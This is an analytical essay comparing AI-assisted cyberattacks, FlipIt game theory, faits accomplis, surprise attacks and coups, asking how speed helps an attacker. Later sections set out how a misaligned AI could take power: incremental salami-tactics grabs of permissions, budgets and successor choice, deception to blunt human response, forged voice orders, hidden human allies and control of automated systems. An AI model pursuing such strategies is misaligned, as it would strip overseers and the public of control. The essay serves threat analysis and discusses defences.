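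A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until none did. This is close to what Boyd meant by getting inside an opponent's decision cycle, because the defender's new detection rule may be out of date by the time it reaches customers. Earlier groups rewrote and tested their malware by hand, so evading each new rule took time and money.

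Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one method that had worked, with small changes for each target. The group tried and failed to access an unreleased Claude model by more than a dozen routes.

Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is speeding up the pace of cyberattacks* (2026) mentions an attack that took 10 hours with AI and would normally have taken two weeks. That is about 34 times as fast in calendar time, or 8 times as fast if the two weeks mean 80 hours of human work. At either speed, an attacker would often finish before a defender who takes a day or two to respond, though the human time in such comparisons is an estimate.

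Anthropic selected its most notable cases and sees only attackers who use Claude. None of these intrusions involved Anthropic's strongest models. The techniques were familiar, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step.

Criminals have mostly used AI to prepare attacks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67% used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Malware development happens before the defender has anything to detect, so speeding it up doesn't reduce the time the defender has to respond. But the share of accounts that they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period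 to 56% in the second, partly because more attackers asked for help inside networks they had already entered. Better detection by Anthropic may also have contributed.

### Hutchins's case against "machine speed"

Hutchins argues that security companies misuse the phrase "machine speed" when they claim that AI has made attacks too fast for people and that only AI can stop them. Attackers automated break-ins decades ago. Language models are also among the slowest forms of automation, and Hutchins puts the leading ones at 30 to 400 tokens a second. OpenAI's Ultrafast service is faster, at 750 tokens a second, but a computer infected with the Slammer worm would have sent out about five copies of it in the time the service takes to produce one token.

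Human attackers still carry out most of the steps between gaining a first foothold and controlling the network. Hutchins thinks a simple script could do this in most networks, and that criminals haven't bothered to write one because they already succeed often enough. The breakout times CrowdStrike reports were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he sees little evidence that AI caused the trend.

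He says defenders can take days to respond to an alert, because an analyst has to check it, declare an incident and pass it to other departments, which then discuss what to do. If repair takes 30 minutes and the average breakout takes 29, an attacker working at human speed beats a defender whose AI reads alerts in a millisecond. An AI defender also has a harder job, because an attacker usually sees at once whether a step worked, while the defender has to work out where the intruder is, what they took and whether they are gone.

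Hutchins recommends removing what the attacker needs. If Windows keeps passwords where an intruder can't read them, and every machine has a different administrator password, an intruder who compromises one computer can't use its passwords to get into the others. For the alerts that remain, he would let ordinary software disconnect the computer and lock the account immediately. The preventive measures lengthen the attack or make it impossible, so they work however much faster the attacker is than the defender.

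flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* agrees with these recommendations but objects to the evidence. Hutchins accepts CrowdStrike's 29 minutes as a solid number and rejects its finding of an 89% rise in activity by attackers who use AI, although both come from the same customers and the same press release.

His evidence that AI attackers are weak is also dated. He cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, even though nobody was defending it. Each attempt cost $2,500 to $12,500. But the success rate was still rising as the institute gave the model more tokens, and the criminals in Anthropic's September report used weaker models than Mythos to break into real companies.

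The argument is strongest for attacks that follow a known path, but it doesn't settle what happens when that path is blocked. A script tries the steps its author foresaw and then stops, as WannaCry stopped encrypting files once its kill switch was active. An agent can read an unfamiliar configuration, work out why a step failed and try something else. Good prevention blocks the routine attacks first, so the remaining intrusions are those in which the attacker has to adapt. For these, the relevant comparison is between a language model and a human hacker.

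An agent can think at length and still act quickly. It can spend an hour writing a program that acts in milliseconds, then look at the results and write another. NotPetya's developers could have done the same by hand, but they would have needed days for each new version.

### When moving more often pays

*FlipIt* (Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game that models a long contest between a defender and an attacker for one computer or account. Either player can move to take control at any moment. The defender might do this by resetting a password or reinstalling a machine. Neither sees the other's moves, so a player learns who was in control only by making a move. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus a fixed amount for each move they make.

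Suppose the attacker moves every *A* days, the defender moves every *D* days, and neither knows the other's schedule. If the attacker is slower, each of the attacker's moves falls at a random point between two of the defender's, so the attacker keeps control for *D*/2 days on average. That happens once every *A* days, so the attacker is in control for *D*/(2*A*) of the time. If the attacker is faster, the same reasoning gives the defender a share of *A*/(2*D*) and the attacker the rest. The table shows the attacker's share when the defender moves every 10 days.

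| Attacker moves every | Attacker's share of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 100 days | 5% |
| 20 days | 25% |
| 10 days | 50% |
| 5 days | 75% |
| 1 day | 95% |
| 2.4 hours | 99.5% |

Moving ten times as often as the defender raises the attacker's share from 50% to 95%. Another tenfold increase adds only 4.5 percentage points, and the extra moves soon stop being worthwhile.

Cost matters as much as speed. If a move costs each player as much as one day of control is worth, the game is in equilibrium (neither can do better by changing their own rate) when both move every two days. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to a tenth of that, the attacker still moves every two days in the new equilibrium, but the defender moves only every 20. The attacker then holds the resource 95% of the time, because resetting it more often would cost the defender more than the extra control is worth. A defender has the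 same advantage when its moves cost less than the attacker's. If that defender moves slightly more often than every two days, the attacker's best choice is to stop playing.

Knowing when the opponent moves can help more than moving often. If a company resets its passwords every 10 days on a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns the schedule and returns an hour after each reset holds the account 99.6% of the time, while moving no more often than the company. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender can remove this advantage by moving at random intervals.

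FlipIt assumes that every move succeeds and that the loser can always take the resource back. This suits a computer that its owner can wipe and reinstall, but it leaves out harm that regaining control can't undo. A thief who controls a database for four minutes in a year may copy all of it, even though the thief's share of the time in control is less than a thousandth of one percent.

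## Surprise attacks and faits accomplis

A state that loses an island can usually send troops to retake it, but it may decide that the island isn't worth a war. States that seize territory often count on this, and keep what they took. By contrast, a company can't take back a database that a thief has copied.

### How a fait accompli works

*Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without provoking a major war, defines a *fait accompli* as a deliberate change to the status quo without the adversary's prior consent. The state takes territory first, rather than demanding it under threat and waiting for an answer, and the victim must then accept the loss or escalate.

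Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, uses the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" to explain why the order of moves matters. If only one party could still have prevented an accident, the doctrine holds that party responsible. When two states both want to avoid war, the advantage often goes to the one that has already arranged things in its favour and left the other the last chance to avoid a clash. For example, if one state's soldiers already occupy another's island, the owner has to start the shooting to get it back.

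In the model in *Salami Tactics*, the victim accepts the loss when retaliating would cost more than the present and future influence it expects to save. One simple way to write this is

C > q × (L + F)

where C is the cost of retaliating, q is the chance that it works, L is the value of what the attacker took, and F is the value of what the attacker would probably take next if nobody punished it. If the island is worth 10, the likely later losses 20, the chance of success one half and the cost 40, the victim expects to save 15 by spending 40, so it gives up the island.

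An attacker can influence all four quantities. It can fortify the island to raise C and lower q, choose an island that matters little to its owner, and promise to take nothing else. Hitler, for example, justified annexing Austria by appealing to national self-determination.

Speed helps an attacker occupy an island before the owner's forces can block the way. But speed doesn't make the occupation irreversible, because the owner can still decide to accept the losses needed to retake the island.

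### What the record of conquest shows

The political scientist Dan Altman has compiled the main data on such seizures. His book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war.

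An earlier study by Altman, which *Salami Tactics* cites, found that since the First World War states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threat. States may have attempted more seizures than threats, so this doesn't mean that a seizure is nine times as likely to succeed.

The targets also had little in common with a national government. According to War on the Rocks, most of the seizures involved small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. Attackers choose places they expect to keep, so their past success probably overstates their chances against other targets.

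Even so, Altman finds that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Argentina captured the Falkland Islands from Britain within hours on 2 April 1982, expecting Britain to protest and then negotiate. British troops did not land in force until seven weeks later, but they recaptured the islands by mid-June.

In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman recommends countering faits accomplis through deterrence and reversal rather than defence. He often favours tripwires, small forces that could not stop an attack but whose loss would draw a stronger country into the war. The Western garrisons in West Berlin served as a tripwire during the Cold War. A tripwire can deter even a very fast attacker, because the stronger country can still respond after the seizure is complete.

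### Why surprise succeeds despite warnings

Most victims of surprise attacks had good evidence that an attack was coming. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) shows that the United States could read Japan's secret diplomatic codes and usually predicted its moves. But the evidence of an attack on Hawaii was scattered among several agencies and mixed with signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some reports, and secrecy kept others from people who needed them. The warnings look clear today because we know which signs mattered.

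Betts's *Surprise Attack* (1982) argues that surprise attacks succeed mostly because political leaders do not believe the warnings they receive. Stalin had plenty of evidence that Germany would invade in June 1941, but he thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might provoke it. In 1950, according to War on the Rocks, American forces in Korea saw many signs that China was about to intervene. General MacArthur and his staff considered intervention irrational and did nothing.

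*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* notes that leaders who act on a warning can still choose the wrong response. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, Washington sent commanders in Hawaii a war warning. The army commander there, Walter Short, worried mainly about sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that guards could watch them, which made them easier to bomb.

The defenders of Pearl Harbor had about an hour's warning on 7 December 1941. At 6:53 an American destroyer reported attacking a submarine near the harbour entrance, but senior officers wanted confirmation. At about 7:20 radar operators reported a large group of aircraft, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. The first bombs fell at about 7:55. Japan lost 9 aircraft in the first wave and 20 in the second, which arrived about an hour later,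 when the gun crews were ready. The first wave might have met similar resistance if someone had acted on the radar report.

Wohlstetter later compared Pearl Harbor with the Cuban missile crisis. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), she wrote that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". She recommended preparing a range of responses so that leaders can choose one that suits uncertain evidence.

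Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being right and a successful surprise attack would do 100 units of damage. Full mobilization would prevent all of the damage, or 10 units on average, but it costs 20, so it isn't worthwhile. Moving aircraft to other airfields would prevent half of the damage, or 5 units on average, and costs only 2, so it is worthwhile. A government that has prepared only for full mobilization will probably wait for better evidence, which may not come until the attack begins.

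An attacker doesn't need to be fast when the defender's leaders spend weeks disbelieving a warning. Germany spent about eleven months planning and preparing its invasion of the Soviet Union and still caught Stalin's forces unprepared.

### Four attacks compared

| Attack | Time to the main gain | First organized response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 2 hours: Japan sinks or damages eight battleships | Anti-aircraft fire within minutes; the US declares war the next day | Six of the eight ships return to service; Japan surrenders in 1945 |
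| Six-Day War, 1967 | About 3 hours: Israel destroys some 300 Egyptian aircraft | About 4 hours: Jordan shells and bombs Israel | Israel wins in six days, later returns Sinai and keeps other territory |
| Crimea, 2014 | About 3 days: Russia controls the peninsula | 2 days: Ukraine puts its forces on alert; US sanctions order after a week | Russia annexes Crimea and still holds it eight years later |
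| Kyiv, 2022 | Never: Russia planned to topple the government within days | Within hours: Ukraine counterattacks at an airport near Kyiv | Russia withdraws from the region after about five weeks |

Japan wanted the oil and other resources of Southeast Asia, and it attempted a fait accompli to get them. It hoped to conquer the region while the American fleet was out of action, fortify a ring of islands, and then negotiate a peace that let it keep most of its gains. The attack on Pearl Harbor gave Japan about six months of conquests, but it also killed 2,403 Americans and united a divided public behind the war. In June 1942 Japan lost four aircraft carriers at the Battle of Midway, and it never regained the initiative.

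In 1967 speed brought a much more lasting advantage. Israel attacked at 8:45 Cairo time, after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a fighter in under ten minutes, so each aircraft flew about four missions a day, roughly twice as many as its opponents' aircraft did. Egyptian commanders reported victories to their superiors, and President Nasser did not learn the truth until that afternoon, when his army in the Sinai had already lost its air cover.

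Israeli pilots had rehearsed the attack for years, so most of the work was done before the three hours began. The victory did not end the conflict. Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack of their own in 1973, and Israel returned Sinai by 1982 in exchange for a peace treaty with Egypt. But Israel still held the West Bank and the Golan Heights more than half a century after capturing them.

Of the four cases, Crimea fits the theory most closely. Soldiers without insignia seized the regional parliament before dawn on 27 February 2014. Russia already had a large naval base on the peninsula, so it avoided much of the slow work of moving troops there. Ukraine's president had fled, and its parliament approved a new government only that day. Ukraine's leaders chose not to fight, partly because Russian troops near the border might have invaded the rest of the country.

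Eight years later Russia tried to take Kyiv. Russian planners assumed that a rapid assault would topple the government in days, with President Zelensky dead, captured or in exile, according to *Russia's Spies Misread Ukraine and Misled Kremlin as War Loomed*. Within hours of the invasion, helicopters landed a few hundred soldiers at Hostomel airport, just outside the city, to hold it for transport planes carrying reinforcements. Ukrainian troops counterattacked the same day and shelled the runway, and the planes did not land.

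Ukraine's leaders hesitated much as Betts would expect. prm.ua's *How Zelenskyy Prepared for War* reports that two days before the invasion, Ukraine's security council considered martial law, which would have made it easier to move troops. Zelensky feared a panic, and parliament approved only a mild state of emergency. But the armed forces took the kind of modest precaution that Wohlstetter recommended. They moved many aircraft and air-defence systems to new positions shortly before the attack, so Russia's first missiles hit a number of empty sites.

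Foreign intelligence services misjudged Russia's invasion of Ukraine in different ways. The Intercept (2022) reported that American reports predicted Kyiv would fall in a week or two at most. An investigation in the Taipei Times (2026), based on more than 100 interviews, found that the CIA and MI6 foresaw the invasion but expected a quick Russian takeover. Other European services did not believe Russia would invade, the investigation found. Modern War Institute's *Surprise, Surprise* observes that Ukraine's resilience surprised both Russia and the United States. More thinking time would have helped Russia's planners only if it had led them to question their beliefs about Ukrainians.

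Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its attempt to take Kyiv in 2022 are useful to compare because the attacker and victim were the same. Russia kept Crimea, which Ukraine's leaders judged not worth a war, but failed to take Kyiv, which they could not give up. The difference in stakes can't fully explain the outcomes, because Ukraine's army was also far stronger in 2022 and had eight years' experience of fighting in the east.

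A broader comparison suggests that the lasting gains of 1967 were unusual. In *Backfire*, Helfstein (2011) studied centrally planned surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990. The attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their larger aims. The most damaging surprises led to particularly bloody wars, in which victims fought back even though their chances of winning had fallen. Helfstein explains this with prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. But these victims all kept some ability to fight after the first blow, and an attacker that could remove this ability would have less to fear from a victim's willingness to take risks.

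### When the victim stands to lose everything

People would have a much stronger reason to fight a misaligned AI that tried to disempower humanity than to fight over an island. In the earlier formula, suppose the victim would lose 1,000 instead of 30. Even a 10% chance of success is then worth 100, so the victim should fight at a cost of 40. It should also take measures it would otherwise refuse, such as shutting down power stations or destroying its own data centres. The attacker therefore has to go much further to reach the point of no return.

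Denmark is a counterexample. Germany invaded it on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government surrendered within hours although the country was losing its independence. The government saw almost no chance of winning, and Germany offered fairly mild terms. If the chance of success in the numerical example falls to 1%, fighting is worth only 10, and surrender is again the better choice. An AI might also get people to surrender if it could convince them that resistance was hopeless and that they would live tolerably afterwards. People who expected to die anyway would have little reason to surrender.

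People would also need to realize what was at stake in order to respond strongly. A government that mistook the first hours of an attack for a software fault or an ordinary crime would respond only as strongly as if it were losing an island. Deception could therefore do more than speed to keep its response weak.

### Taking power in small steps

An AI could instead take many limited steps, each too small to provoke a response. Strategists call this "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have cut his rivals away "like slices of salami". Schelling thought a child must have invented the method. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, wades a little, and is soon swimming out of sight.

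An AI using salami tactics might first gain permission to send messages without approval, then control of a budget, then the right to choose its own successor. The conditions that favour these tactics could all hold. Once a company relied on the AI's work, it would find each permission hard to take back, especially if it had dismissed the employees who used to do that work. Every request could also have a legitimate reason, which would make people less afraid of the next one.

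But the method depends much more on patience than on speed. *Salami Tactics* warns that the more frequent and brazen an attacker's steps are, the more its victims will suspect that its aims are unlimited. Suppose an AI needs 20 steps and must wait 180 days after each before people will accept another. If planning each step takes ten days at human speed, the whole campaign takes 3,800 days, or about ten years. An AI that plans 100 times faster needs 3,602 days, which is about 5% less. It could take all 20 steps in one afternoon, but people would then respond to the combined loss.

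Schelling writes that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well and is less likely to provoke violence, though it takes longer. A sudden invasion is likewise harder to leave unanswered than a blockade, which does little harm on any one day. An AI that used its full speed would therefore give people the clearest signal to fight back.

High throughput could shorten the campaign by letting an AI take a small amount from each of a thousand organizations at the same time. Each might decide that its loss was not worth a fight. This works only as long as nobody connects the losses, and a common supplier may see a pattern that each victim misses. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign against about 30 organizations partly because the attackers used its model.

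People can use slow pressure too. In June 1945 French troops occupied part of northern Italy against the wishes of their allies, and France announced that it would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Schelling recounts that President Truman, rather than attack, told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The threat worked because the army depended on those supplies. An AI that still relies on its developer's servers is similarly vulnerable, but each small step it takes toward controlling its own electricity and computers weakens this kind of pressure.

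## Coups d'état and the seizure of key nodes

In a coup d'état, a small group takes control of a state much stronger than itself. The plotters don't have to defeat the whole army if they can take over the government that commands it. Once under way, a coup takes about 13 hours on average, according to Time's *How to Seize a Country*. If a few hundred people can do this at human speed, faster plotters might find it easier still, but that depends on why coups succeed, which scholars disagree about.

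### Speed and technical centres

The classic account of coups is the strategist Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968). In his definition, a coup begins with "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus" (quoted in Quinlivan, 1999). The plotters then use that segment to take control of the rest of the state from the government.

Luttwak thinks a coup is most vulnerable after the plotters come into the open but before they control the state's machinery. In that period they have to win control of officials and soldiers while already using them to control the country. Resistance within the state encourages resistance in the country, and vice versa, and this chain reaction can defeat the coup. He therefore wants the plotters to move as fast as possible and to delay the government's response by neutralizing its forces before they can act. A regiment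 loyal to the government does no harm to the coup if the government falls before its orders reach the regiment.

The method works only where few people hold power. As the book-review site The Worthy House summarizes the argument, power in a modern Western state is spread too widely to seize quickly, and its officials are unlikely to obey people they regard as lawbreakers.

The Italian writer Curzio Malaparte had put more weight on technology in *Technique du coup d'état* (1931). He credited the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in 1917 to Leon Trotsky's small teams, which took over the telephone exchange, power stations and railways while the government guarded its ministries. On this view, the *key nodes* (the few places, people and channels through which a state commands and communicates) are mostly technical. Trotsky ridiculed the book for ignoring political conditions. Most of the Petrograd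 garrison had already stopped obeying the government, so the teams met little resistance. Holding a telephone exchange can stop a government from giving orders, but it doesn't make anyone obey the people holding it.

### Making success look certain

The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a rival explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014). He interviewed officers in Ghana who had taken part in coups or resisted them, and compiled a dataset of attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to the historian Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side they expected to win. The choice is hard because officers on the ground can't easily tell how a coup is going and picking the wrong side is extremely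 dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

A coup is then a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. In a simple example, two commanders, A and B, lead the units that will decide the outcome. Both prefer the existing government, but neither wants to fight the other. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

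| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A joins the coup | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |
| A stays loyal | −5, −5 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will join with probability *p*, joining is worth *p* − 5(1 − *p*) to A and staying loyal is worth −5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). A does better by joining if *p* exceeds 7/13, or about 54%. The same is true for B, so a coup that both commanders dislike can succeed if each believes the other will probably support it.

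With more participants, a small change in beliefs can move everyone at once. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models people who gain *b* if they join a successful coup, lose *k* if they join a failed one, and get nothing if they stay out. Joining is worthwhile if the chance of success is above *k*/(*b* + *k*). Even when everyone has nearly exact information about the regime's strength, a person on the borderline between joining and staying out can consider every turnout, from nobody to everybody, equally likely. If the coup needs a share θ of potential participants to join, that person puts its chance of success at 1 − θ, so people join whenever θ is below *b*/(*b* + *k*). If the gain is three times the loss, everyone joins a coup that needs 74% of potential participants, but no one joins one that needs 76%.

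This is why Singh's plotters want the main broadcasting station. They use it to announce that they have already won and that the important commanders support them, which may become true because people believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in *Australian Outlook*. He argues that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers because generals can use their authority and contacts to spread the same belief. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also warns American officials that declaring a coup too early can turn an unstable attempt into a fait accompli.

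In Singh's account, speed helps a coup only if it makes success look more likely. A coup looks strong if it seizes ten buildings in an hour, but it also looks strong if its leader calmly tells a meeting of generals that they have all agreed to it and nobody objects.

Orbach accepts the coordination theory but doubts that ideology matters as little as Singh thinks. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers were leaning towards joining them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Few soldiers could defy a ruler they considered divine, whatever they expected others to do. Strong convictions can also outweigh expectations in the two-commander game. If serving the new regime is worth −3 instead of 1, each commander joins only when at least 78% sure that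 the other will. If it is worth −5, as bad as fighting, joining is never the better choice, however sure they are of each other.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the most widely used count of coup attempts, which Powell and Thyne still update. It covers illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove a country's leader, and an attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The count now includes more than 490 attempts since 1950. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 successes in the data from 1950 to 2024, about half of the attempts.

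Later events have hardly changed that rate. In late 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed to do so in Benin, all within eight weeks, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025). In August 2026, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger to the data and said substantial revisions would follow.

Coup attempts have become less common since their peak in the 1960s, but their success rate has stayed fairly stable. Africa is the main exception to the decline, with 10 successful coups since 2020, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*.

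A success rate of one half overstates the chances of a typical plot, because the dataset leaves out plots that the authorities stopped before an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses a broader definition, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, or 41% of all cases if conspiracies count as failures.

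Plotters also choose weak targets. In the data Baker and colleagues use, the system of rule was on average less than 6 years old where coups succeeded, 11 where they failed, and 17 in years without an attempt. Nearly all plotters start inside the state, with soldiers who already follow them. The figures are therefore weak evidence about an outsider's chances against a long-established democracy.

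### Three failures

The table measures time from the first public act of each attempt.

| Attempt | A leading opponent speaks out | The attempt fails | Main channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Within hours | About 2 days: the plotters cancel an assault and withdraw their troops | Telephone, fax, foreign radio |
| Turkey, July 2016 | About 2½ hours | About 9 hours: soldiers holding a bridge in Istanbul surrender | Mobile phones, private television, mosque loudspeakers |
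| South Korea, December 2024 | About half an hour | About 2 hours 35 minutes: parliament votes to end martial law | Livestreams, messaging apps, live television |

Hard-line Soviet officials in Moscow cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home and announced that they had taken over. They did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, or cut the lines to the parliament building where he and his supporters gathered. Yeltsin's staff sent out appeals by telephone and fax, and foreign radio stations broadcast them back into the country. Even the state evening news showed him speaking from a tank.

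The plotters had far more soldiers than Yeltsin. But Orbach, citing Singh's study, writes that Yeltsin's side spread exaggerated reports of troops deserting the plotters, who came to doubt that their own forces would obey. The plotters called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment. This is hard to explain if a coup is a battle that the stronger and faster side wins.

The Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce that the military had taken power. Singh told WNYC Studios that the statement lacked credibility because no leader put his name to it. About 15 minutes after the announcement, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared by video call on the private channel CNN Türk, where a presenter held a mobile phone up to the camera, and asked people to go into the streets. Soldiers shut down CNN Türk only after the call. Crowds surrounded tanks, all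 the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and more than 250 people died before it collapsed.

A faster planner might have silenced that channel in time. Orbach thinks this would no longer be enough, because a modern country has too many television, internet and social media channels for plotters to control. He also takes the crowds as evidence against Singh's view that civilians rarely affect a coup's outcome.

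South Korea's attempt was a self-coup, in which a leader in office illegally removes the limits on their power. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m., and the order banned all political activity. The opposition leader Lee Jae-myung livestreamed his journey to parliament and asked the public to come too, while lawmakers used messaging apps to call one another to the building. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of parliament demands it, so everyone knew where to go and what to do. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

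Soldiers had landed at South Korea's parliament more than an hour before it voted to lift President Yoon's martial law in December 2024. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Thinking faster would not have made him carry out the order.

### Rival forces

Many governments keep armed units, such as a presidential guard or a militarized police force, outside the regular army's chain of command. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coup attempts more likely to fail. Plotters have to win over or defeat a second organization whose members often expect to lose their positions if the government falls. Its resistance also undermines the plotters' claim that everyone has joined the coup.

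De Bruin finds little evidence, however, that counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Creating a new force may provoke a coup in the short term, because the army resents the competition. If rival forces fight over a coup, it can grow into a civil war. Quinlivan adds that protecting a regime in this way weakens its armed forces against foreign enemies.

Niger's military rulers survived a coup attempt of this kind on 29 August 2026. The rebels included junior officers and frontline soldiers, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) reports that the presidential guard pushed them back from the palace and retook an air base with Russian help. State television was off the air for just over an hour. The rebels' ranks fit Singh's theory, but force still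 mattered because the guard also had to fight.

A separate command can slow a seizure even without fighting. On the night of Yoon's declaration, the army command responsible for Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody had told it the purpose of the flight. Without the delay, the soldiers would have found far fewer lawmakers inside. A defender could arrange similar delays for AI agents, for example by requiring approval from two systems that different companies built and different officials control. The delay helps only if the two systems don't share faults or loyalties.

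### What an AI could inherit

Coup-makers don't need to build an army or a tax office, because existing soldiers and officials keep working and obey whoever appears to have won. The closest study of how AI could change this is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It is mainly about people who use AI to seize power, and describes three dangers: AI workers loyal only to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI. A misaligned AI would resemble a system with a secret loyalty, except that it would be loyal to its own aims.

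An AI attempting a coup could take control of automated systems more directly than of anything else. Most machines carry out commands from anyone with the right credentials, whereas soldiers consider who is likely to win. An AI that controlled enough of these machines would not have to persuade anybody, and Malaparte's emphasis on technical centres would then be right. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson says the extreme case is an army of robots that can fully replace soldiers. If the law let a head of state program the robots to follow his orders alone, he would no longer need human soldiers willing to break the law.

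Davidson thinks a coup might succeed with the support of only a small share of a state's AI systems. If 10% secretly supported it and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win unopposed. Telling AI systems to stay out of politics therefore favours whoever moves first. Telling them to resist coups is also risky, because they might mistake a lawful change of government for an illegal one, or an attacker might trick them into doing so.

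States still depend on people, which limits what an attacker gains from AI. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to return power to civilians because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Sufficiently capable AI could replace workers who refuse to cooperate, but agents of roughly human ability can't yet replace the people who repair power lines or drive fuel to a data centre.

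An AI could also give orders in someone else's name. Soldiers who would not knowingly serve a machine might obey a message that seems to come from their own general. During the plot against Hitler in July 1944, Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion surrounded Berlin's government district on orders that claimed Hitler was dead. Propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels then put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. Remer recognized the voice and turned his battalion against the plotters. An AI that can imitate voices could now forge both the order and the phone call used to check it.

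Speed matters more for forged orders than for most other steps in a coup, because a forgery works only until the real commander can contradict it. An AI could call hundreds of officers at once, but any of them may check with the supposed sender before acting, so each extra call raises the risk of exposure, as each extra insider does in the five-step plan. Code words and face-to-face confirmation would make checking more reliable. If officers know that any message may be fake, they may do nothing until they can confirm it. This protects the government from false orders, but leaves it without help if the attacker controls enough machines to proceed without the officers.

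The last possibility is to work through human allies. An AI has no rank or claim to office, so announcing openly that it had taken power would probably unite officers against it. Many would see serving it as no better than fighting it, so a promise of victory would not change their choice. A general or president could instead claim power in their own name while the AI did the planning and stayed hidden. The ally might not know that the AI had its own aims.

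The soldiers would then obey the ally, who could order them to shut the AI down. Coup leaders face the same problem with the people who put them in power. The elite unit that helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in Madagascar in 2009 sided with protesters against him in 2025, and he fled the country. An AI would be safer from betrayal if its ally had already replaced most soldiers and officials with machines, but then few people would be left to protect the ally from the AI.

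## How fast governments detect and respond to crises

The defender in the earlier example needs 12 hours to detect an attack, decide what to do and act. Real institutions often take much longer. Official reviews and company records contain enough dates to time each part of the response to four recent crises: a bank run, a faulty software update, an espionage campaign and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

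### A guarantee in one weekend

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the 16th largest bank in the United States, announced a heavy loss on its bonds. The next day, depositors withdrew about $42 billion. Managers expected depositors to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, according to MPA's *Fed calls for shakeup of banking rules after SVB failure*. Together, the two days of withdrawals would have equalled about two thirds of the bank's assets. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

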